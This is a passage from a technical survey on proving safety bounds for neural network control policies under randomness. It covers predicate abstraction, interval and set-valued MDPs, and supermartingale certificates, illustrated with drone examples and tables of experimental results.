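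**The system allows each path, but no single start state allows enough of them to produce the reported risk.** Suppose a gust during the approach throws the drone left or right, each with probability 0.05. A drone thrown left hits a wall, but only if it started at the left edge of its lane. A drone thrown right hits a mast, but only if it started at the right edge. If one group contains both edges, the merged model can add the two probabilities and report a risk of 0.10, although no flight has a risk above 0.05. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang identified this problem for systems without a neural policy in *Probabilistic CEGAR*. They use a solver to find the start state whose paths have the largest total probability.

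**The network follows each path from some start state, but no single start state works for all of them.** Suppose the system allows both collisions from every position in the lane, but the network avoids the mast when a flight starts on the left and the wall when it starts on the right. The paths again have no common start state, this time because of the policy.

In the last two cases, the algorithm picks a start state for each path that does not fit with the others and adds predicates that separate these start states.

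Solvers for networks offer little support for maximising a total, so in step 5 the algorithm picks one set of paths with the highest possible probability, ignoring the network, and checks only whether the network can follow all of them from a common start. Another set might have passed, so the algorithm can miss a real counterexample in one round. It still eventually stops with the right answer, because every refinement separates at least two states that shared a group and there are finitely many states. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own group.

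### Results on planning tasks

To get bounds without choosing a limit in advance, Vinzent and colleagues run the algorithm repeatedly, raising or lowering the limit in steps of 0.05 and keeping the predicates. The upper bound comes from the merged model and the lower bound from paths that passed every check. They stop when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

The experiments cover three kinds of planning task. In Blocks, the policy moves blocks that may fall, and having too many on the table is unsafe. In 8 Puzzle, tiles may slide into unsafe positions. In Transport, a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Some policies use an action filter, which removes impossible actions before the policy chooses the network's highest-scoring action. The table shows some of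 the results. For Blocks and 8 Puzzle, it covers policies trained without regard to the cost of moves. Transport policies are not divided by whether training considered that cost.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Action filter | Bounds on worst-case failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Blocks | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 Blocks | 16 | yes | 0.41 to 0.65 | limit reached |
| 4 Blocks | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
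| 6 Blocks | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 Blocks | 16 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 454 s |
| 8 Puzzle | 64 | yes | 0.95 to 1 | 9,630 s |
| Transport | 32 | no | 0.10 to 1 | limit reached |

The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 instances. In ten of these, the lower bound was 0.95 or more, so from the worst start state an adversary can make the policy fail almost every time. The other six gave narrow bounds between 0.17 and 0.41. Ten of the unfinished runs, including all four on Transport, ended with a lower bound of 0.10 and an upper bound of 1. These bounds are enough to reject a policy under a 5 per cent limit, but the policy could fail anywhere from one time in ten to every time.

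None of the 32 policies has a worst-case failure probability below 0.10, and the lowest upper bound is 0.19. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure large risks, but they do not test whether it can prove that a risk is small, which the drone's designers need it to do.

Checking a single limit can be faster than computing bounds. For one 4 Blocks policy, the algorithm proved a limit of 0.5 in 399 seconds when checking only that limit, and in 1,145 seconds when searching for bounds. For a network of the same size with an action filter, the single check ran out of time or memory, but the search for bounds proved the same limit in 2,056 seconds.

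### Giving the network to an ordinary model checker

One could also write the network in a model checker's own language and run the checker on the result. Vinzent and colleagues tried this with Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. They turned the network into an automaton that computes the neurons' values in internal steps, and connected it to the model so that its output determines the next action.

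Storm took 180 seconds to solve 6 Blocks with 16 neurons per layer and no action filter, which predicate abstraction solved in 79 seconds. Every other run of every tool exceeded the time or memory limit.

Modest and ePMC can store the neurons' values as real numbers. The other three tools cannot, so Vinzent and colleagues rounded the values to a fixed precision and stored them as integers. They warn that the rounded network may not behave exactly like the original. A small rounding error can change which action scores highest, and a different action can lead to different states. The comparison of running times is still useful, but a bound computed for the rounded network would not be proven for the original.

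The comparison also leaves out COOL-MC, which avoids the internal steps but would still have to list every state the policy can reach from any possible start.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann had similarly compared predicate abstraction with the model checker nuXmv on systems without probabilities. Predicate abstraction proved 14 of 27 policies safe and found 6 unsafe. The model checker proved none safe, though it was sometimes faster at finding an unsafe run.

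### Where the time goes

Adding predicates makes the groups smaller, so each solver query is easier because it analyses the network over a smaller region, but the number of groups can grow exponentially. In the experiments without probabilities, the practical limit was around 80 predicates. On Transport, the new algorithm spent at most 21 per cent of its time analysing counterexamples, and nearly all of that went on checking whether the network could follow individual paths.

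Lists of improbable paths can also become very long. In the earlier drone model with very short time steps, it takes about 693,000 paths for their combined probability to exceed a 5 per cent limit. In the planning tasks, the list grew to more than about 10,000 paths on eight instances, and six of those runs did not finish. Han and colleagues found that in one communication protocol, the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. They describe such lists with regular expressions, which for the drone could be as short as "any number of flying steps, then a crash". Vinzent and colleagues suggest trying such compact descriptions in their algorithm.

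Action filtering makes both problems worse. Without a filter, the network picks action a if a has the highest score. With a filter, the solver must consider for every other action b both the possibility that a scores higher than b and the possibility that b is impossible in this state. Nine of the 13 policies with a filter reached the time or memory limit.

In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) measured how much time filtering adds in systems without probabilities. For a 6 Blocks policy with 16 neurons per layer, filtering raised the time from 98 seconds to 22,756, even with new techniques that simplify the solver's conditions. But leaving out the filter can make a policy look safer than it is, because the run stops when the network picks an impossible action, so it never goes on to reach an unsafe state. One 8 Puzzle policy was safe without the filter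 but unsafe with it.

### Policies that are easier to analyse

The largest of these networks has 128 hidden neurons, compared with 2,048 in the network that COOL-MC ran in the bridge study. Some researchers have looked for policies that are easier for solvers to handle instead of trying to verify larger networks. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to policies made of many decision trees. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues) uses networks whose hidden neurons are logical formulas. Each hidden neuron computes the "and" or the "or" of some of its inputs, and a final layer scores the actions with weighted sums of the results.

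Putrich and colleagues trained these logical networks to imitate 26 ordinary neural policies, then checked whether each could ever reach an unsafe state, with no probabilities involved. Within 24 hours and 16 GB of memory, predicate abstraction gave a conclusive answer for only 5 of the ordinary policies, compared with 12 of the logical networks trained to copy the original's choice of action and 16 of those trained to copy its scores for all actions. The largest reduction in time was from 22,528 seconds to 43.

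Most of these verdicts were "unsafe", and other methods can often find an unsafe run easily. Sampling found one for 18 of the 21 ordinary policies that verification had left undecided. Verification proved only four of the networks that copied scores safe, the same number as for the ordinary policies. The networks that copied scores were also worse at their tasks. Those selected for ease of verification reached the goal in 57 per cent of runs on average, compared with 83 per cent for the originals.

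## Continuous states and the division of space into cells

Predicate abstraction, as described above, needs variables that are bounded integers, but a real drone's position and speed vary continuously. Its random disturbances usually do too, so a single step can lead to infinitely many states. The usual remedy is to cut the space of states into finitely many regions, called cells, and to treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. Suppose the next state depends on the present state, the network's output and some random noise. Building the interval MDP then takes four steps:

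1. Divide the region of interest into cells, and add one unsafe state for everything outside it.
2. For each cell, use a neural-network verifier to bound the network's output over all the states in the cell.
3. Put these bounds through the equations of motion to find where the next state can lie before the noise acts.
4. For each cell the system might enter next, find the least and the greatest probability that the noise carries it there.

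Let x be the drone's sideways position in metres. At each step the network adds a correction u, so the next position is x + u plus noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. Take the cell where x lies in [0, 1], and suppose a verifier has shown that u lies in [0.2, 0.5] throughout it. Before the noise, the next position m = x + u lies in [0.2, 1.5]. The probability of landing in the cell [1, 2] is

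Φ((2 − m)/0.5) − Φ((1 − m)/0.5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This is greatest when m is in the middle of the target cell, at 1.5, and least when m is as far from the middle as it can be, at 0.2. The interval is therefore [0.05, 0.68].

A drone at an exact position has a single probability of landing in [1, 2]. The interval is wide because this probability varies greatly across the cell, so smaller cells give narrower intervals. If x lies in [0.5, 1], m is at least 0.7 and the interval shrinks to [0.27, 0.68]. For the other half of the cell, it is [0.05, 0.48].

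Once every pair of cells has its interval, value iteration with the sorting procedure computes the worst-case risk. This is at least as high as the real risk because the true distribution from any point in a cell lies within that cell's intervals.

### Bounding the network on a cell

The second step can also loosen the bounds. For example, a small network might output relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so it bounds the output between −0.5 and 1. The true range is only 0 to 0.5, because the second neuron is large only when the first is.

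Better verifiers keep track of how the neurons are related. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number v, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ v(z − l)/(v − l).

A linear program with these constraints finds the exact range, 0 to 0.5, for the tiny network. For larger networks, the range it finds is still somewhat too wide. Mixed-integer programming finds the exact range by giving each undecided neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

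Many controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of outputting a number. For these controllers, the verifier finds every action the network can choose somewhere in the cell. If there is only one, the network adds no imprecision in that cell. If there are several, the adversary may pick any of them, even one that the network chooses in only a small part of the cell.

### The price of each dimension

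With 50 cells along each axis, a system with two variables has 2,500 cells. One with six variables, such as a drone's position and velocity in three directions, has 50⁶, or about 16 billion. Storing a single 8-byte number per cell would take 125 gigabytes, without storing any transitions. Gaussian noise can in principle move a system from any cell to any other, so even the two-variable system can have up to 6.25 million probability intervals, one for each pair of starting and ending cells.

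Halving the width of the cells to tighten the intervals multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. This growth is one reason researchers are interested in certificates called supermartingales, which don't require cells.

Some methods build only the cells that the system can reach from its starting region within a fixed number of steps, instead of covering the whole space. The number of cells then depends on how quickly the possible runs spread out, as well as on the number of variables.

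### Controllers that fail or choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to controllers with faulty hardware. In their experiments, each action sticks with probability 0.2, in which case the system carries it out twice. Everything else is deterministic, so an exact state has two possible successors, with known probabilities.

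The method splits a box of states until the network picks a single action in each part. It then computes one successor box for the normal action and another for the repeated one. Because the probabilities are always 0.8 and 0.2, the result is an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary chooses the part of the box where the system starts each step.

The method covered seven steps of two standard control tasks: keeping a pendulum upright (two variables) and balancing a pole on a moving cart (four variables). The pendulum's MDP grew to about 225,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes, while the MDP for the cart had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the failure probability was 0.

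Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned to policies that choose their actions at random. The probabilities vary from state to state within a cell, so each action needs an interval of probabilities instead of a single value. The network gives each action a score, and an action's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's score. Suppose that within a cell the score for "descend" lies between 1 and 2 and the score for "hover" between 0 and 1. The probability of descending is highest, at 0.88, when its score is 2 and the score for hovering is 0, and lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 1.

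If an interval is too wide, the method samples the network at 1,000 points in the cell and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It repeats this until every interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. The table shows some results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Merging means that when a new region lies inside one already explored, the method reuses the older region.

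| System | Steps | Shape of cells | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

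The analysis with octagons proves that the ball's controller never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 for the same controller is entirely due to looseness. Octagons fit better because their sloping sides can follow a relationship between two variables, such as height and speed. Most of these horizons are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours.

### How looseness compounds

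Merging loosens the bounds because it lets the adversary restart from anywhere in the older, larger region. A fixed grid has the same effect at every step. Suppose a drone drifts 0.1 metres to the right per step, with no randomness, and there is a wall at x = 5. Starting just left of x = 1, the drone takes 41 steps to reach the wall. If the cells are 1 metre wide, the adversary can place the drone near the right edge of its cell before every step, so the abstract drone moves from [0, 1) to [1, 2), then to [2, 3), and so on, and hits the wall after five steps. With cells half as wide it takes nine steps, and with cells 0.1 metres wide it takes the correct 41.

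Errors in probabilities accumulate as well. Suppose the true risk is 0.001 per step but the cells give a bound of 0.02. Over 50 steps, the true risk grows to 4.9 per cent and the bound to 64 per cent. Over 200 steps, they reach 18 and 98 per cent. The bound is still correct, but as it approaches 1 it no longer distinguishes a good controller from a terrible one.

Making every cell smaller usually takes too much computation, and it is unnecessary in most of the space. If every cell that the drone might enter next has nearly the same risk, it hardly matters which one the adversary picks. Adaptive splitting therefore divides a cell only when its possible successors differ a lot in risk.

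*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) has the clearest measurements. Katz, Julian and colleagues verified networks for an open-source relative of the collision-avoidance systems discussed at the start. Once a second, the networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The state has four continuous variables: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until they meet horizontally. A fifth variable, the previous advisory, determines which of nine networks to use. A collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

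The aircraft's accelerations are drawn at random from a short list. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, down or not at all, and one time in five the pilot accelerates against an advisory to climb or descend. For each combination of accelerations, Katz and colleagues find the cells the aircraft could enter and assign the combination's full probability to the most dangerous cell.

They first tested the splitting rules on a smaller version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound on collision probability for encounters that start 40 seconds (40 steps) before the aircraft meet. A cell is split when the difference in risk between its possible successors exceeds the threshold.

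| Splitting rule | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split where the network's advice varies | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also split by successors' risk, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also split where different advice carries different risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

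Nearly all the improvement came from using finer cells in the narrow band of altitudes where a collision is close. The partition in the first row already has fine cells wherever the network's advice changes, so knowing the advice precisely was not enough. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as in the last row.

On the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605 over all starting positions. The bound is highest when both aircraft start out descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below. For level flight the bound is 0.0473, and simulations gave similar but slightly lower risks. The random model uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about pilots, so these figures are not estimates of the danger in real flights.

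### What can replace the intervals

The intervals discard information, so a bound can also be tightened without splitting cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row, numbered 1 to 6. The noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges. In the first range the system lands in cell 1 or 2, in the second in cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. Which of the two cells it enters depends on the exact starting point and noise.

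No single cell is certain to receive any probability, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others. The interval MDP therefore allows the distribution 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, although the fifth range of noise always leads to cell 5 or 6.

Their alternative is a set-valued MDP, a kind of model that dates from a 2007 paper on planning. It keeps the probability of each range of noise fixed and lets the adversary choose only among the cells that this range can reach. For a failure probability, the one-step equation becomes

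x_s = Σ P(c) · (the largest x_s′ among the cells s′ that range c can reach), summing over all ranges c.

Suppose the failure probabilities from cells 1 to 6 are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The intervals give 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38. The set-valued model gives 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30. Katz and colleagues had in effect used the same rule, with a short list of accelerations instead of ranges of noise.

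Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and ranges of noise, the set-valued model never gives a looser bound than the intervals. They also tried adding intervals for overlapping groups of cells, which helped less and required a linear program for each update. The table compares plain intervals with set-valued models on two simple vehicles and the temperatures of connected rooms. The gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

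| System | Variables | States | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, intervals | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19 | 5 |
| Vehicle with steering noise | 3 | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13 | 28 |
| Three rooms | 3 | 1,729 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The rooms experiment is the closest to checking a trained policy, because its controller is a fixed table and the task is to check it over 15 steps. None of the experiments used a neural network. Each room has 12 temperature ranges, so every extra room multiplies the number of cells by 12. Six rooms would need about 3 million cells, and ten would need 62 billion. The set-valued model makes the gap grow more slowly, but the number of cells still grows just as fast.

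It also leaves one source of looseness in the bound. In the worked cell, suppose the drone fails if it lands below 0 or above 2. The true worst-case risk is 0.34, when m is 0.2. The probability of landing below 0 is highest at that same m, at 0.34, but the probability of landing above 2 is highest when m is 1.5, at 0.16. Both kinds of model allow these two maxima to occur together, which gives a risk of 0.50. In the set-valued model, the adversary can put the drone near the left edge of its cell when the noise pushes left and near the right edge when it pushes right. If the cell is split in half, the higher of the two halves' bounds is 0.37.

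### Guarantees for a range of control inputs

If a bound covers every position in a cell, it can also cover every control input in some range. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, use this to leave a controller some freedom. They assign each cell a small set of allowed inputs and compute the transition interval as

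[min P(s′ | x, u), max P(s′ | x, u)], over all states x in the cell and all allowed inputs u.

Solving the interval MDP then gives a probability of reaching the goal safely, and this probability holds for any allowed input the controller picks. During operation, a separate optimiser picks the inputs that save the most energy or keep the system closest to its target.

For a simulated car with three variables and 4,400 cells, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.997 with a single input per cell. Moderately wide sets of inputs lowered it only to 0.992. Slightly wider sets lowered it to 0.121, and the time needed to build the model rose from about half a minute to 42 minutes. Having a choice of inputs helped much more in a task where a weak car must climb a hill. The average cost fell by 53 per cent, while the guaranteed probability went from 0.991 to 0.987. However, each online decision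 took about 7 seconds on a laptop.

These guarantees have no time limit. Looseness has less chance to build up than in a task that never ends, because a run ends when it reaches the goal.

Riccardi and colleagues did not test a trained network, but the guarantee applies to any rule that respects the allowed sets. A network could therefore replace the optimiser behind a safety filter like the one Huynh and colleagues suggest. Nobody would need to analyse the network, although the filter might make it perform worse.

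### Adding the wind

In the experiments of Bacci and Parker, Katz and colleagues, and Gracia and Lahijanian, the only adversarial uncertainty comes from dividing the state space into cells. Faults, random policies, accelerations and noise all have known probabilities. In the work of Riccardi and colleagues, the noise also has known probabilities, and the controller chooses the inputs left open.

Other work on neural controllers has the opposite limitation. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* lets the aircraft accelerate in any way within given limits and assigns no probabilities to those accelerations. Widening the limits can make encounters unsafe. Katz and colleagues object that, under such an analysis, one disastrous sequence of accelerations is enough to reject a system, however improbable that sequence is. Their own bound avoids this but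 would not cover an intruder that deliberately steers towards the other aircraft.

The tools in the latest competition for neural controllers also work without probabilities. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise controller with six variables that must keep its distance for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions, after the car in front brakes. Another is a vehicle with four variables that must reach its goal within 50 decisions, despite a small error in its acceleration that can take any value within fixed limits.

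The tools can handle six variables here because they follow one small set of starting states forward in time instead of dividing all of space into cells. In a benchmark with a cart on a spring, the starting box is 0.1 wide in each of four variables and the safe region is 4 wide, so the proof covers only starting states within less than a millionth of the safe region's volume.

Competition among tools for probabilistic models is at an earlier stage. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) mainly introduces new benchmarks, including a water distribution network. It also adds three recent tools and a set of simplified problems, because some tools could not be compared directly before.

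Adding the drone's wind to an interval MDP is simple in principle. If the wind is either calm or gusty, each cell gets one set of intervals for calm and another for gusts, and the adversary chooses between them. If the wind can push the drone up to 0.3 metres either way, the range of m in the worked cell grows from [0.2, 1.5] to [−0.1, 1.8], and the probability of landing in [1, 2] then lies in [0.01, 0.68].

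The wind and the cells then contribute to the same maximum, so a high bound may reflect a dangerous wind or merely coarse cells. One test is to simulate the original drone in the winds that the adversary chose. If it crashes about as often as the bound allows, those winds are dangerous. If it rarely crashes, the cells may be too coarse, and splitting them may lower the bound.

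## Certificates that bound failure without a finite model

With cells, the cost of a proof depends on how many of them it takes to cover the space. A supermartingale certificate is a single function V that gives every state a number. V is never negative, and from every state its expected value after one step is no higher than its present value. (In probability theory, a supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a casino.)

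Suppose V is 1 at the start and at least 10 in every unsafe state. We follow many runs and stop each one if it reaches a state where V is at least 10. The average of V over the runs can never exceed 1. If a share q of the runs have stopped, they contribute at least 10q to the average, and the rest contribute at least 0. So 10q ≤ 1, and the probability of failure is at most 1/10.

With an adversary, the expected value must not rise under any of its choices:

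Σ P(s, π(s), w, s′) · V(s′) ≤ V(s), for every state s and every wind w.

In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum. The bound holds even if the adversary remembers the whole run or chooses its actions at random, because the inequality holds at every step for every action the adversary can take.

For the drone, let V be 1 in flight, 0 after a landing and 10 after a crash. The expected value of V after one step from flight is 0.02 × 10 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.6 in calm air and 0.03 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.0 in gusts. Neither exceeds the in-flight value of 1, so the crash probability is at most 1/10 = 0.10, which is the exact worst case. A crash value of 11 would fail because the expected value in gusts would be 1.03. The updraught leaves V at 1, which the condition allows.

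Dividing these values by 10 gives one probability bound per state, the kind of certificate Storm produces for a finite MDP. But V can also be a formula that covers infinitely many states.

### A formula for every position

Let x be the drone's sideways distance in metres from the middle of a lane, with a wall 5 metres away on each side. At each step the policy halves x, the wind pushes the drone up to 0.3 metres either way, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves it again. Try V(x) = x². The worst wind pushes away from the middle, so the expected value after one step is

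(0.5|x| + 0.3)² + 0.25,

where 0.25 is the variance of the noise. Near the middle this is more than x², so V is not a supermartingale. But it is never more than 0.37 above x², which is enough for a flight of limited length. Over N steps the expected value rises by at most 0.37N, and V is 25 at the walls, so a drone that starts in the middle hits a wall with probability at most 0.37N/25. For 10 steps, that is 0.148.

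The same calculation with V(x) = x⁴ gives a bound of 0.012, while the true risk is below one in a billion. The bound's tightness depends heavily on the choice of function. But no function can give a useful bound for a flight that never ends, because the noise has no upper limit and will eventually push the drone into a wall.

Control engineers call functions like these stochastic barrier functions. If the policy is a neural network, someone must first prove that it at least halves the distance at each step, which a network verifier can check.

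The tool StochasticBarrier.jl finds barriers automatically. It builds an interval model from cells, then finds the barrier by convex optimisation (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026, in another *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Its developers built it for systems that include neural networks, but its 2026 competition results are for deterministic systems, so they don't show how well it handles noise.

### Proving that the drone also lands

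A useful requirement also includes a target, such as a landing. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, give conditions under which a system reaches its target with probability at least p, without entering an unsafe state first:

- V is at least 0 everywhere;
- V is at most 1 in every starting state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
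- for some fixed ε > 0, the expected value of V falls by at least ε per step from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

The first three conditions limit the risk of failure, as before. The strict decrease in the fourth condition forces the run to end. V starts at no more than 1, falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε.

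We can prove that the drone lands with probability at least 0.89 by setting the crash value to 1/0.11, or about 9.09. The expected value of V is then 0.03 × 9.09 + 0.70 = 0.973 after a gusty step and 0.582 after a calm one, so V falls by at least 0.027 in expectation whatever the wind does. With the updraught, V can stay at 1, so the fourth condition correctly fails.

Žikelić and colleagues state the conditions for systems whose disturbances all have known probabilities. Here the decrease must hold under every wind, which extends the conditions to an adversary. If there is no target and ε is 0, the conditions reduce to those for a stochastic barrier function.

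### Training a second network as the certificate

It is easy to guess x² for a policy that halves x, but much harder to guess a function for a neural policy that balances a pendulum. One can train a second network to be V instead. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) did this to prove that neural policies stabilise two systems. Žikelić and colleagues extended the idea to reach-avoid requirements with a loop between a learner and a verifier:

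1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for unsafe states.
2. Train V on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition. The policy can keep training at the same time.
3. Check the conditions on a grid of points that covers the whole space.
4. If they all hold, report the guarantee. Otherwise, add the violations to the training sample, make the grid finer and return to step 2.

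The check has to cover the states between the grid points too. For this it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If L is the Lipschitz constant of V, moving the input by a distance d changes V by at most L · d. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion. If every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, it is enough that at each grid point

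expected value of V after one step < V − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

The margin τK bounds how much the two sides can change between the grid point and any nearby state. To bound the expected value, the verifier splits the noise into small ranges and passes each range through the networks with interval arithmetic. It also uses interval arithmetic to check the starting and unsafe states.

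Suppose K is 20 and V falls by just over 0.1 per step. Then τ can be 0.005, and a square 2 metres wide needs about 160,000 grid points. The number grows quickly with each added variable, as it does with cells, and exceeds 25 billion for a system with four variables. But the verifier checks each point only once and need not store the transitions between points. The looseness does not build up from step to step, so the guarantee can cover runs of any length.

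Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on a simple linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with two state variables. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each run had a three-hour limit. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 per cent, respectively. When they instead trained V only to show that the system reaches its target, and worked out a safety bound afterwards, they got 83.4 per cent for the linear system, 47.9 per cent for the pendulum and no result for collision avoidance.

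### When no certificate turns up

Training may never produce a V that passes the check. The algorithm then runs out of time and returns "Unknown", which is the right answer, because there are several possible reasons:

- the policy may really be unsafe;
- a certificate may exist, but training did not find it or the network was too small to represent it;
- V may be a valid certificate, but the grid is too coarse or the Lipschitz constants too loose to show it;
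- the policy may meet the requirement although no certificate exists.

The drone is an example of the last case. It lands with probability exactly 0.90 in constant gusts. But proving 0.90 requires a crash value of 10, and gusts then keep V at exactly 1, so there is no strict decrease. Every probability below 0.90 has a certificate. The gap is larger when a run is certain to reach its target but takes infinitely long on average, as when a walker on an endless line steps left or right with equal odds. No certificate of this kind exists for such a run, because a strict decrease would imply a finite average time.

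One can prove that a policy is unsafe by swapping the roles of the target and the unsafe states. This proof needs only one bad wind, whereas a proof of safety must cover every wind. For the drone, the value is 1 in flight, 0 after a crash and 1/0.91, or about 1.099, after a landing. In constant gusts, the expected value after one step is 0.27 × 1.099 + 0.70 = 0.997. This is strictly below the starting value of 1, so the drone crashes with probability at least 0.09.

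Žikelić and colleagues also tried to verify policies that had received only a fifth of the usual training. With the policy fixed, the loop failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it gave guarantees of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. These guarantees apply only to the repaired policies. Anyone who must approve a network already in use needs to verify it with the policy fixed, which is harder.

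### Higher probabilities and more variables

A 90 per cent guarantee is too weak for most aircraft, and stronger guarantees require a much steeper V. For a 99.9999 per cent guarantee, V must rise from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states. If the start and the unsafe states are a metre apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, so the grid has to be extremely fine.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to output the logarithm of V. It then has to climb only from 0 to 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The decrease condition becomes

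log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(state) − ε,

where V now stands for the logarithm and E for the expected value. In one of their examples with a threshold of 99.99 per cent, this allows a grid more than 60 times as coarse along each axis, which in two dimensions means about 3,600 times fewer points.

They also compute smaller Lipschitz constants. The standard method multiplies together the layers' largest possible rates of change, even if the neuron that changes fastest in one layer has little influence on the next. Accounting for that influence, and for ReLU passing on only part of a change, lowers the bound for a tiny example network from 10 to 4.

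The table compares this method with the paper's own implementation of the earlier one. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and a method counted as successful if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

| Task | Variables | Highest probability, earlier method | Highest probability, new method | Average time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
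| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | below 90%, if any | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 s |

With the new method, raising the required probability from 80 to 99.9999 per cent at most roughly doubled the running time on the two-variable tasks. The number of variables is now the main obstacle. In preliminary tests on a four-variable system, the loop proved probabilities of up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. The loop also accepted policies from four other training algorithms, adjusting them while it trained the certificate, though no single choice of settings worked on every task.

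Some recent work tries to reduce the effort. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for guarantees that still hold when part of the system changes, so that the loop need not start again. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) constructs a controller and its certificate together without network verification, which helps designers but not someone who needs to check a trained network. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, makes the more basic objection that neural certificates and related methods either require an accurate model or fully known, differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

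### Requirements on endless runs

A patrol drone may have to return to its base again and again. This requirement is omega-regular, but neither a reach-avoid nor a safety requirement. Omega-regular properties are a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for the whole class, but it can only prove that a requirement holds with probability 1.

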